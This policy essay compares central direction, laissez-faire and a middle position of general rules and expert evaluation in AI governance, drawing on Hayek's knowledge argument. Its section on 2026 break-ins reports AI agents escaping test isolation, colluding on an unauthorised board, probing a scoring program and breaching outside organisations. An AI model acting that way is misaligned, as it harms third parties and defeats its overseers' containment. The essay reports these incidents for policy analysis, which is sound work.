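# Between central planning and laissez-faire: governing AI by general rules and expert technical judgement

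## What does the middle position propose?

Under the middle position, a legislature forbids the most dangerous uses of AI and makes developers answerable for the rest, through rules that apply to everyone. Technical experts work out how to carry out those rules and whether a particular system is safe. This position rejects the two extremes that arguments about AI governance tend towards. One is central direction, in which a public authority decides what developers build, which of them build it and how. The other is laissez-faire, in which legislators make no rules for AI and only ordinary law applies, such as liability for harm.

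People use the names of the two poles loosely, but central direction differs from strict regulation. A law that requires every developer to protect its models from theft is regulation, because it sets a condition, perhaps an expensive one, that any company can meet. An example of central direction is a board that decides whether the next model gets trained at all. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes such a board for a government-led project to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). The board would approve or refuse the training of a large model each time the project wanted to cross a new threshold of computing power, as well as certain research uses of models the project had already built.

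Under laissez-faire, existing law still applies to AI. Dickinson (2026) defends this approach in *Law Proofing the Future* and proposes no new statute. He argues that judges can extend tort law (the law of compensation for injuries), contract law and criminal law to new machines case by case. He leaves a little room for new law, provided that it is rare, modest and general.

The middle position is built on general rules, which are announced in advance and apply to everyone in a described situation without naming any person or firm. This idea owes much to the economist Friedrich Hayek, but the middle position adopts it without his reluctance to legislate.

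### The three parts

The first part is a short list of outright prohibitions enacted by an elected legislature. Evidence of safety cannot lift them unless the law itself provides an exemption. Their purpose is to protect people from risks they did not consent to. An engineered epidemic, for example, would reach people who never used the product, so the decision to forbid such a risk should rest with representatives whom those people can vote out of office.

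The middle position also proposes accountability duties. A developer must disclose what it knows about its systems, report accidents, submit to audits and answer for harm, but it still chooses its own technical methods. Urs Gasser, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Governing AI With Intelligence*, distinguishes rules that constrain, such as a city's ban on facial recognition, from rules that level the field, such as disclosure requirements, which narrow the gap between what companies know and what everyone else knows. Most accountability duties are of the second kind.

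The middle position leaves the method open because developers understand their own systems best, but imposes a duty because they also have a commercial interest. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, base their recommendations on the assumptions that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices and that their incentives do not match the public interest. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, find the same arrangement in SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check the claims. At least one large developer, OpenAI, now says it wants such binding duties. In September 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes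 for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI may have several motives, so its request is weak evidence that the duties would work, but it shows that the idea has moved beyond academic papers.

The third part, technical judgement, is meant to ensure that decisions are made competently. A technical judgement is an expert's finding on what a system can do, how likely a harm is, or whether a safeguard works. Few legislators could make such a finding, and a statute could not contain it because it concerns a model that did not exist when the legislature voted. So the legislature delegates to another body the power to fill in or apply its rules.

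Legislatures have long delegated technical decisions to expert agencies. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), which draws lessons from administrative law, points out that the agency ends up knowing more than the legislature that created it. This gap is the reason to delegate, but it also makes the agency hard to supervise. The paper proposes limiting the power delegated and reviewing how it is used. In November 2026 California's government recommended a similar arrangement, in which the state would set mandatory safety standards and licensed outside bodies would turn them into test procedures, as reported in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

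Few writers set out all three parts as one package, though some come close. CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* calls for a treaty with a list of prohibited uses and behaviours, auditable verification, and an independent body to monitor and enforce. ("Red line" is the usual term in this literature for a limit that nobody may cross.)

### Frontier models, evaluations and audits

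Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Schuett and colleagues count a system as frontier if it can perform a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced systems in existence. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, and sets no fixed threshold for model size or the computing power used in training. It adds that the boundary shifts with the tools and permissions that people give a model. If the frontier moves, a statute cannot contain a permanent list of frontier models, and somebody has to keep making technical judgements about which companies the rules cover, even before any models are tested.

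An evaluation is a test of a model. The testers might give it exam questions in virology, try prompts meant to get past its refusals, or measure how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. In an audit, an outsider examines a developer's systems or safety practices against a stated standard. The auditor may well run evaluations, and may also read internal records to see whether the company did what it promised.

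The value of an audit depends on the standard it applies. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of a state auditing bill distinguished minimum compliance, meaning that a system meets existing legal requirements, from an advanced grade for systems that go substantially beyond them. If the law required little, a company could pass the compliance audit with a dangerous model. An independent verifier is an outside body that tests systems or audits practices.

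### One model under three regimes

Suppose a frontier developer plans a new model that will be good at biology, because biologists will pay for that. Nobody yet knows whether it will also be able to guide someone with no laboratory training through making a pathogen that could start an epidemic. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives this worry some official backing. It refers to "multiple instances of apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons", but gives no details and doesn't claim that any succeeded. It is therefore evidence that some people would try, but it doesn't show how much the AI helped them.

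Under central direction, the developer, or the state laboratory that has replaced it, submits a plan before the model exists. The authority may approve the plan, refuse it, give the work to another team, or order a version with less biology in it. It can base its decision on the pathogen risk, but also on anything else the government cares about. If it refuses, the model isn't built, and the hospital that wanted it for reading scans doesn't get it.

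Under laissez-faire, the developer decides how long to test its model, whether for months or for an afternoon. It has reasons to be careful, since a disaster would ruin its reputation and might ruin its finances. If somebody uses the model to make a pathogen, criminal law applies to that person, and the victims or their families can sue the developer. A court then examines how dangerous the model was, but only after the outbreak has happened.

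Under the middle position, the developer doesn't need permission to build the model. But before anyone planned this model, the legislature had enacted a general rule against releasing any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen capable of mass casualties. The rule doesn't mention any company or training method. The developer also has an accountability duty to test for this kind of help before release, hand over the results and give an independent verifier access.

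The experts might then give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, set both groups harmless tasks that need the same skills as harmful ones, and compare how far each group gets. Specialists would meanwhile try to get around the model's refusals, since a safeguard that fails after ten minutes of persuasion offers little protection.

If the experts find that the model gives substantial help, the ban applies, and the developer cannot release it however valuable it might be to hospitals. If retraining removes that help, the developer can release the model. The ban has not changed, but the evidence shows that it doesn't cover the retrained model.

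A small trial of a new model is likely to leave experts unsure whether the model breaks the rule, and the result then depends on who bears the burden of proof. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would put that burden on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. An inconclusive trial would then keep the model off the market. If the state bore the burden instead, the same data would allow the model's release. Biologists can't determine which arrangement is right, so the legislature has to settle it in the rule.

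### Two things it resembles

The middle position is a proposal about who decides which question, and the amount of regulation can vary a great deal within it. A country with one prohibition and a required yearly report would fit, and so would a country with twenty prohibitions and auditors based in the laboratories. A board that approves nine out of ten projects as it sees fit is lenient, but it still practises central direction because its members have discretion, the power to decide a particular case without a rule that fixes the answer.

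Schuett and colleagues place legal requirements on a spectrum of specificity, from "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" to a rule that names the test protocol a developer must follow. The vaguer the requirement, the more its interpreter gets to decide. A legislature that enacted only the requirement to be safe and secure would follow the middle position in form but leave nearly all of the substance to the interpreter.

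A separate middle position concerns timing. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser want institutions that revise their rules as they learn, instead of a choice between passing the wrong rules now and waiting until the risks are clear. A legislature could adopt this advice, the three-part division, or both.

The middle position asks experts to judge what an AI system can do, but not what risks society should accept. It therefore also differs from rule by experts, in which specialists decide both. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) makes a narrower version of this point, arguing that a company that supplies frontier models may be the best judge of a model's danger in the abstract but badly placed to judge whether a particular action is acceptable in a particular business. The same seems true of outside scientists. A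 virologist can assess how much a model would help a novice create a dangerous virus, but training in virology doesn't settle how much epidemic risk a population should bear in return for faster drug research.

Some proposals are borderline cases. In the CIVICUS Lens plan, a United Nations scientific panel would define "technically clear and verifiable red lines" for states to endorse. The plan is a version of the middle position if governments debate the list and remove items from it, but not if they sign whatever they receive, because then the panel would be making the law.

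### When is a model "too dangerous"?

The legislature decides what nobody may do, and experts judge whether a particular model does it. This division of labour becomes less clear when a rule uses a phrase like "too dangerous", which compares an amount of danger with the amount somebody is willing to accept.

Some invented figures make this easier to see. Say the experts agree that releasing the biology model would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The increase is 2 in 100,000, and multiplied by a million deaths it comes to 20 expected deaths a year. Say they also agree that the model would speed up medical research enough to save 200 lives a year. On a plain count of lives, release wins by 180. Plenty of reasonable people would refuse anyway. They might hold that losing a million people at once is far worse than losing the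 same number one by one over many years, since it could bring down a society, or that nobody may impose such a gamble on people who had no say in it. Two experts could accept every number in this paragraph and still disagree about the release, and further testing would not bring them together. (Real estimates would be nowhere near this precise, which makes matters worse.)

They disagree about the risk threshold, the level of estimated risk above which an activity must stop or needs more safeguards. Under the middle position, the legislature chooses this threshold. The World Economic Forum (2025) recommends both a technical and a social criterion for drafting red lines. The behaviour should be well defined and measurable, and crossing the line should clearly violate society's norms. Experts can check whether a behaviour is measurable, but they have no special authority to judge what a society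 finds intolerable.

How much risk a model poses is a factual question, but the answer depends on more than the model. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes risks that come from a system's capabilities from risks that arise when those capabilities interact with the system's surroundings. For example, instructions for assembling a virus are less useful to a novice if the firms that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, which is the aim of a bill that California's legislature sent to the governor in 2026. An unchanged model could therefore be above a country's risk threshold this year and below it next year.

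Experts also face these choices when they test a model. The rule in the example forbids "substantial help" to "a novice". Before the trial begins, somebody has to decide whether a second-year biology student is a novice, and whether to measure the model's help against a search engine or against the rival models already on sale. If every rival gives the same help, the new model adds a great deal compared with a search engine but almost nothing compared with its rivals. These decisions can determine the trial's result, and a legislature will not foresee them all.

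Evidence can also change the limits themselves. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) treats records of AI incidents as material for identifying and refining red lines as well as enforcing them, which gives the people who collect those records some influence over the limits.

Central direction has the same difficulty. The board in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* is supposed to rule only on technical safety and leave strategy to other parts of government, but the paper concedes in a footnote that there is no bright line between the two in practice. Under that plan, one government is still responsible for both. The middle position gives them to different institutions, so an unclear case also raises a dispute over which institution should decide it.

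## Why not central direction, and why not laissez-faire?

Two institutions that share a decision will sometimes quarrel over it. A single authority could decide everything instead, or the legislature could leave AI alone. Either would be simpler than the middle position, and both have serious defenders.

### The case for a single authority

Proposals for central direction differ mainly in who would be in charge. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series opposed to such proposals, describes a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, to lock down the AI laboratories and launch a national effort called "The Project". Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying he had long thought artificial general intelligence might be better as a government project, though he considered this unlikely on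 the current trajectory.

Others want the state to take over existing companies. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a government-run fund. The government would get voting shares, board seats and the power to block decisions it considered bad for citizens, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), which calls this the worst idea Sanders has ever had. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies. Sanders argues partly that everybody should own a share because AI learned from everybody's books, songs and computer code. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for nationalization because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control.

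A public stake is not in itself central direction. The US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* reports that the holding has since grown from $10 billion to $50 billion. Kalash's *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026) suggests small non-voting stakes in AI companies that benefit from public computing power or contracts, which would bring in money without giving the government a say in decisions. The Sanders fund could veto a product, so it would be central direction even though the companies stayed half private. Kalash thinks nationalisation has already begun, through equity stakes, subsidies, the allocation of computing power and national-security vetoes. Vetoes and the allocation of computing power matter most here, because officials can use them to choose who builds what.

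The campaign group PauseAI has proposed a world authority. According to the summary in The Intelligence Curse, the authority would decide when anyone could train a model with more than a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) or deploy a general-purpose model, even if individual countries objected. The parameter threshold is so low that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, exceeded it.

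One reason to want central direction is that competing companies race each other. Suppose two companies each have a new model, and both would like three more months to test it. If only one waits, it loses customers, and perhaps the investors who would have paid for its next model, so both release early. A single national project has no domestic rival, but it may still race a foreign government. Only a world body would remove that race as well.

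Secrecy is another reason for central direction. A trained model is a file, and a thief who copies it gets most of what its developer spent a fortune to make. A state can probably guard one site with vetted staff more easily than several companies can each guard their own. Teams within a single project could also tell each other about near-misses that competing companies would have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

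The best argument for central direction is that it can prevent harms too large to correct afterwards. Nobody can recall a stolen model or undo an epidemic. A ban on release comes too late if thieves take the model before release, or if the model does damage while its developer is still testing it. If developers need an authority's approval to train a model, the authority can act before a dangerous one exists.

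The Intelligence Curse argues that such an authority would also control technological progress and, once advanced AI did most of the work, economic production. The essays quote PauseAI itself admitting that centralisation could create "a single point of failure". Promises that such power will be temporary or benevolent have a poor record. Acemoglu (2023) cites the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, arguing that Stalin had sufficient information and used it to extract as much grain as possible. A general rule leaves less room for this kind of abuse because it applies to the government's friends and enemies alike.

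R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against central management on the grounds that every technological revolution brings calls for it, always with the same argument. A familiar argument can still be right in some cases. Governments kept nuclear weapons under state control, and hardly anyone proposes to privatise them.

### Hayek's argument about knowledge

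An honest authority would not abuse its power, but it might still plan badly. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that it would, because no centre could know enough. (He is better known for *The Road to Serfdom*, published a year earlier.)

Hayek begins by supposing that one mind knew everyone's preferences and every available resource and technique. Finding the best use of the resources would then be a matter of logic. Mathematically, the rate at which one good can replace another without loss must be the same in all their uses. Suppose a cannery would give up two hours of labour for another kilogram of tin, and a foundry would give up five. The resources are not yet in their best use, because both would gain if the cannery traded the foundry a kilogram of tin for three hours of labour.

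Society never faces this easy problem, because nobody holds all the data. Knowledge is scattered among many people in pieces that are incomplete and often contradict each other. Everyone who runs a business makes plans, so for Hayek the dispute is about whether one authority should plan the whole economy or many people should each plan their own part.

The case for central direction depends on which kind of knowledge matters. Hayek concedes that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, though he adds that someone has to choose them. But much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who fills the half-empty holds of tramp steamers, an estate agent who hears of passing opportunities, and anyone who knows of an idle machine. Society benefits from what these people know only if they make the relevant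 decisions themselves or willingly take part in them.

Central planners' knowledge also goes out of date. In Hayek's view, economic problems arise only because things change. If a country could fix a plan for years and stick to it, central planning would be much less formidable. In practice, a manager struggles every day to keep costs down, and a plant keeps running because one supplier steps in when another fails to deliver.

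People also cannot simply send what they know to the centre. A central office works with statistics, which lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and a decision may depend on those details. Hayek concludes that the decision has to rest with the "man on the spot".

The man on the spot sees only his own surroundings, so he also needs a way to fit his plans to everybody else's, and prices give him one. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. The price rises, so users economise on tin, and the effect spreads to its substitutes and to the substitutes for those. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although hardly any of them know why tin became scarce.

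A board that directed all AI development would face the same difficulty. It would have to know which hospital most needs help with its scans, which small company could provide it cheaply, and which odd research idea deserves a month of computing time. If it blocked a model with dangerous biological abilities, it could count the losses hospitals reported, but not the uses nobody had thought of yet.

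### Does AI rescue the planner?

For decades, people have proposed computers as the answer to Hayek's objection to central planning. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* describes how Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962 to run the planned economy. They balked at the price, equivalent to more than a trillion dollars today. AI has revived the hope. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, quote the legal scholar Feng Xiang's claim that it presents, for the first time, "a real alternative to the market signals".

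Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, work out a formal version. They ask whether an organisation does better when local managers own its assets or when headquarters does. If a café manager's knowledge of neighbourhood tastes can't leave her head, the model favours local ownership, which agrees with Hayek. AI changes two things. It can turn much of that knowledge into data that headquarters can own, and it increases how much data headquarters can process. Once the knowledge can move, and if the managers are all alike, central ownership is certain to do better whenever

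λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

N is the number of managers and K is the number whose assets headquarters can keep track of. λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and α is the share of that value, before coordination raises it, that a manager could get without headquarters. With 100 managers and an α of 0.2, if headquarters can keep track of only 10 managers, coordination has to multiply the value of extra effort about twelvefold before the formula guarantees that centralisation is better. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough.

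They also have examples from before current AI systems. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

However, both companies bought and sold in markets they didn't plan. In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, Davidson takes up the economist Murray Rothbard's point that a company can plan internally because outside markets supply it with prices, while an owner of the whole economy would have none to go by. Even General Motors, with its elaborate internal controls, discovered in a 1924 downturn that it lacked reliable data on sales of its own cars.

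Davidson also separates information, which AI handles well, from knowledge that exists only once someone has to choose. In an example he borrows from the economist Lynne Kiesling, most people couldn't say what they would pay for a can of sparkling water until they are standing in an airport, thirsty, next to a free fountain. An AI trained on past choices can guess what they will choose, but the choice doesn't exist yet. Some of Davidson's case depends on the limits of language models in 2023, such as their failure to generalise beyond their training data. Better models weaken that part of his case but don't affect the point about prices.

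Cosmos Institute makes a similar argument about new products. When Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its market research had consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People came to want one partly because it existed. A faster computer would not have helped Sony's researchers, because the preference they were asking about hadn't formed yet.

This seems right about invention but weaker about routine stock control, which Walmart ran very well from the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect a general drift towards centralisation, but say that local decisions may keep an advantage in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty. AI development fits that description, so even their model gives little support to a board that would direct it.

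Acemoglu agrees that AI doesn't make central planning workable, because Hayek was concerned with how an economy creates information as well as how it processes it. But he argues that the companies leading AI development are also centralising information, and that a large share of humanity may end up getting its information from the same model. Knowledge and power may not stay dispersed without rules, so anyone who wants decentralisation may have to support regulation. He named Google and Microsoft in 2023, and the leaders have changed since, but the argument applies to any small group of dominant companies.

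### Allocating tin and forbidding a hazard

Hayek's argument is about allocating resources, which a legislature doesn't do when it bans help with pathogens. A central planner deciding who gets tin needs millions of changing facts about other people's businesses. Legislators already know that an epidemic would be terrible, which is what they need to know to forbid models that give novices substantial help in causing one. Somebody then has to find out what a given model can do, but that is mostly a scientific question, and scientific knowledge is the kind Hayek was willing to leave to experts.

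Prices don't help much with this hazard either. A tin shortage raises the price of tin, so people use less of it. But when a new model raises the chance of an epidemic, nobody pays more, because most of the people at risk aren't buying or selling the model. Prices therefore give the developer no reason to reduce the danger.

The knowledge argument still applies to parts of AI governance. Every ban does some harm that no legislature can list in full, and broader bans do more. A rule against one dangerous ability prevents few harmless uses, but PauseAI's threshold would let one body decide the fate of almost every modern language model, harmless or not. Local knowledge matters for safety too. The engineer who set up a test may be the only person who knows that its network connection is open. A central office that prescribed every safeguard would miss such things, so Hayek's argument supports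 the middle position here.

Hayek's argument is strong against a board that picks projects, but much weaker against a licensing body that only judges whether a model is dangerous. The better objection to such a body is that it concentrates power.

### The case for leaving AI alone

Dickinson applies the same argument to legislators. To regulate driverless cars well, he says, they would need to understand sensors and software, how much risk each person tolerates, and the roads and weather in each town. He notes that scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people, after at least a century of interest in the question, so he sees little hope of writing wise laws about generative AI. He warns that "error becomes law" if legislators act now, because they would fix today's guesses in place and punish anyone who departed from them.

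The damage lasts because laws are hard to repeal. Agencies could keep the details up to date, but rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that many avoid it and rely on informal guidance, which is less accountable. Large developers also influence the rules, because officials who lack expertise ask the people who have it, and the developers then present their own internal practices as the standard for everyone. Smaller rivals struggle to comply. Dickinson draws here on the economist George Stigler, who held that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit.

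*Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, says that the American debate over whether Washington or the states should regulate AI misses the point, because neither level of government has the knowledge "to determine what AI should become". It also predicts that politics would steadily turn limited oversight into expansive control.

The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* argues that developers would instead be restrained by users, who abandon products that harm or mislead them, by fear for their reputations, and by courts, which settle new kinds of harm case by case. The essay borrows the idea of "regime uncertainty" from the historian Robert Higgs, who argued that private investment stayed low in the late 1930s because owners no longer trusted the rules to remain stable. It adds that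 regulators err towards caution because people blame them for disasters but never for delaying a medical breakthrough by ten years.

These are good arguments against a detailed AI code but weaker ones against a short list of prohibitions. Legislators ban drunk driving even though nobody knows the ideal amount of alcohol to drink. A law against a particular danger requires far less knowledge than a law that aims at the best outcome for everyone, and forbidding one use of AI doesn't determine what AI should become. The worry that rules will lock in guesses also has less force against accountability duties that leave the technical method open. The risk of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because the middle position depends on expertise, much of which is inside the companies. The Daily Economy accepts government regulation of AI used as a weapon of war or modified specifically for crime.

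### Costs that fall on other people

Laissez-faire relies on developers having enough to lose that they will avoid external costs, the economists' term for harms that fall on people outside a transaction. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, which is an expected cost of $5 billion. A developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million. Removing the risk would be worth $5 billion to the public but at most a tenth of that to the company. Even a perfect court with perfect evidence couldn't recover more than the company is worth.

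Competition makes this worse, for the reason defenders of a national project give. A company may want to test for longer but find that its rivals won't wait. Customers won't reliably reward caution either, because they can see a model's price and abilities but not the accidents that caution prevented.

Courts and reputations also work by correcting mistakes after they happen. Somebody suffers harm and sues or complains, and others learn from the result. This works well for misleading advertisements and faulty refrigerators, because each failure is small and later buyers benefit from the lesson. It can't work for a harm that kills a large share of the people who would have learned from it.

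### The break-ins of 2026

Until recently both sides had to argue largely from analogy. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from that test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

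METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a separate account on 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked rather than steal the answers.

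On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

AI's errors can take time to come to light, contrary to The Daily Economy's claim that they "become visible instantly". OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents. In Anthropic's case the public waited up to three months to find out, although this doesn't show how long the company had known. Outsiders were also harmed. Hugging Face was the victim of a test that OpenAI was running for its own purposes, and OpenAI's customers could not have prevented this by taking their business elsewhere.

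Self-policing partly worked. Anthropic published its mistakes. OpenAI published a technical report and paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But each company decided for itself what to pause and for how long. Two leading developers also failed to contain their own agents within a few months of each other, in tests meant to reveal danger safely. These failures make it hard to maintain that commercial incentives alone produce adequate containment.

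It is much less clear which remedy would have worked. Both sets of break-ins happened during testing, so a ban on releasing dangerous models would not have stopped them. The middle position would require more testing, and every badly isolated test is another opportunity for a break-in. A national project would have needed to run similar tests, and government engineers can also misconfigure a network. A defender of laissez-faire can point out that hacking was already illegal and that the victims can sue. The damage also seems to have been repairable, so these cases provide little evidence about irreparable harms.

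An outside inspection of the test environment might have found the gaps beforehand, but nobody has shown that it would. A duty to report every breach within, say, three days of discovery might have made Anthropic disclose sooner, depending on when the company found out. The duty could not have made OpenAI report on 13 July something it did not work out until 20 July.

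## Can a middle position hold, or does it slide to one side?

Inspecting test environments and setting a deadline for reports are small interventions. A critic could accept both and still object that small interventions grow, until a country that began with a few safety rules has a ministry deciding which models get built. Hayek (1944) made the best-known version of this objection in *The Road to Serfdom*. He was writing in wartime Britain, where the state already directed much of the economy and many people wanted that control to continue in peacetime. He thought most people hoped for "some Middle Way" between competition and central direction, and he found that hope understandable but mistaken.

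Hayek argues that competition and central direction are alternative ways of deciding who makes what, and that each works badly when incomplete, so a mixture works worse than either would alone. Suppose a government wants to help universities and caps the price of AI computing time at half the market rate. Far more people now want computing time than can have it, and the price no longer reflects how scarce it is. Somebody has to rank the projects to decide who goes first, so a policy meant to control one price leads to a board choosing which research gets computing time.

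Yet three pages before he dismisses the Middle Way, Hayek accepts laws that forbid certain poisonous substances, require special precautions in their use, limit working hours or require sanitary arrangements. He calls such laws "fully compatible" with competition if they bind all potential producers equally and the government does not use them to control prices and quantities indirectly. If a law meets both conditions, he asks only whether the benefit is worth the cost, since every such law makes production more expensive.

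He can hold both views because he objects only to what he calls planning against competition, where an authority decides who produces what. If a legislature bans a poison such as lead in paint, anyone may still make paint, in any quantity and at any price, and the makers will compete to find a substitute for lead. The price of paint still reflects what it costs to produce, so officials have no shortage to ration and no need for a board like the one that followed the cap on computing prices.

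Hayek thinks the state must step in where prices fail to restrain harm to others, such as smoke from a factory. Prices also fail to restrain the epidemic risk that a biology model imposes on others.

His condition about prices and quantities is easy to break by accident, though. A law might require every frontier model to pass a test at an approved laboratory when the only one can test just four models a year. All developers would face the same rule, but whoever managed the laboratory's queue would decide which models reached the market.

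### Rules of the road

Hayek also distinguishes formal rules, which are the general rules of the middle position, from specific orders. He compares this to the difference between the Highway Code and ordering people where to go. Under the Rule of Law, as he defines it, government is "bound by rules fixed and announced beforehand". A planning authority can't work like that because it has to decide how many pigs farmers should rear, which coal mines should operate and what boots should cost, and no principle announced in advance will give the answers. Officials have to weigh one group's interests against another's as the need arises.

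He prefers general rules for an economic reason and a political one. The economic reason builds on his knowledge argument: people know their own circumstances best, but they can plan around them only if they can predict what the state will do. The political reason is that legislators can't use a rule to help their friends if they can't foresee whom it will help. When they know exactly who will gain and who will lose, they are choosing between those people, whether or not they want to.

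A government sets a general rule when it bars everyone from releasing a model that helps make nerve agents, but it directs particular companies when it lets one release its model now and makes another wait until spring.

Many laws are harder to place, and Hayek admits that the distinction is "most difficult to draw precisely in practice". He gives building regulations and factory laws as examples. Legislators may intend such laws to be permanent and to favour nobody, but when one passes, everyone can see which builders will have to pay. The more these immediate effects matter relative to the long-run ones, the closer the law comes to an order aimed at particular people.

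AI laws tend to be close to this border, because a rule about frontier models binds a handful of companies that every legislator could name. Hayek says a rule's immediate effects should not guide the legislature, but outsiders can't easily check whether they did. A senator who wants to hurt one developer can vote for a rule that also has a good safety reason. A rough check is to ask whether the rule's supporters would still want it if the leading company and a trailing one swapped places.

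### What parliament can hand to experts

The middle position needs delegation, and Hayek is well known for distrusting it. His objection, which he develops in several steps, is narrower than his reputation suggests.

Hayek begins with a parliament that has voted to have an economic plan. The members agree because a phrase like "common welfare" hides that they want different things from it. He compares them to people who commit to a journey together without agreeing where to go. The disagreement comes out when someone has to write the plan, and voting may not resolve it. Suppose 100 members split evenly between four plans. Each prefers their own plan to no plan, but would rather have no plan than any of the other three. Every plan then loses to doing nothing by 75 votes to 25, although all 100 voted for planning. They can't build a compromise clause by clause either, because the parts of an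 economic plan have to fit together.

When the public sees that parliament can't do what it promised, more people call for the matter to be taken out of politics and given to experts. Hayek rejects the usual justification, that the subject is too technical for politicians. Changes to the civil law are just as technical, he says, but nobody seriously proposes handing those to a body of experts, because a majority really can agree on general rules there. In a footnote about the Donoughmore Committee, which reported in 1932 on British ministers' law-making powers, he adds that if technical detail were the only trouble, someone could work it out before parliament voted.

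That footnote is less persuasive for AI, because the legislature often votes before the model that needs testing exists.

For Hayek, the main problem is that experts end up choosing between ends. He contrasts an economic planner with a general. Parliament gives the general one goal, and he uses all the means under his command to pursue it until the campaign ends. The planner has to choose between higher wages for nurses and more services for the sick, or between more milk for children and better pay for farm workers. Only someone who knows all the facts can even see which of these needs conflict, so the experts make the choice, and they can't avoid imposing their own preferences on everyone else.

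Delegation is therefore harmless in some cases, as Hayek says, and opposing it as such means attacking a symptom. If parliament has agreed on an aim and delegates only the detail, it can give definite directions and check whether they were followed. Without that agreement, it has to accept or reject the experts' plan whole. Members can complain, and they may stop some flagrant abuses, but they can't direct the plan because no majority supports an alternative. The experts then have arbitrary power even though an elected body gave it to them, since Hayek says it is "not the source but the limitation of power" that keeps power from being arbitrary.

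The comparison with the general oversimplifies a little, because a general also decides how many of his soldiers' lives a town is worth and whose town to defend first. An agreed aim reduces the number of choices between ends that a delegate has to make, but rarely eliminates them.

### Two duties put to the test

Hayek's argument can serve as a test for any duty that a legislature wants to give to experts. The test is whether the legislature has agreed on a goal, so that the experts only have to work out how to serve it and whether a particular model conflicts with it. One way to apply the test is to ask whether anyone could ever show that the experts had decided wrongly by the legislature's own standards.

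One such duty might be "do not release a model that helps make nerve agents". People agree on its aim about as widely as they agree on anything in politics, and nearly every state has joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The experts have to test whether the model gives correct instructions and whether it can spot the mistakes that would otherwise stop a beginner. Two chemists who vote for different parties should be able to reach the same answer, or at least agree on an experiment that would settle it. If they clear a model and another laboratory then shows that it helps people make a nerve agent, everyone can see that the experts were wrong.

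The word "helps" is still a weak spot in the duty. Nerve agents belong to the same chemical family as some insecticides, so a model that is useful to a pesticide company will contain information relevant to both. If the law doesn't say how much help is too much, the experts have to decide how much agricultural research to give up for how much safety, which is a choice between ends. The legislature can settle most of this by specifying the amount of help in the rule, though a small share of cases will remain borderline.

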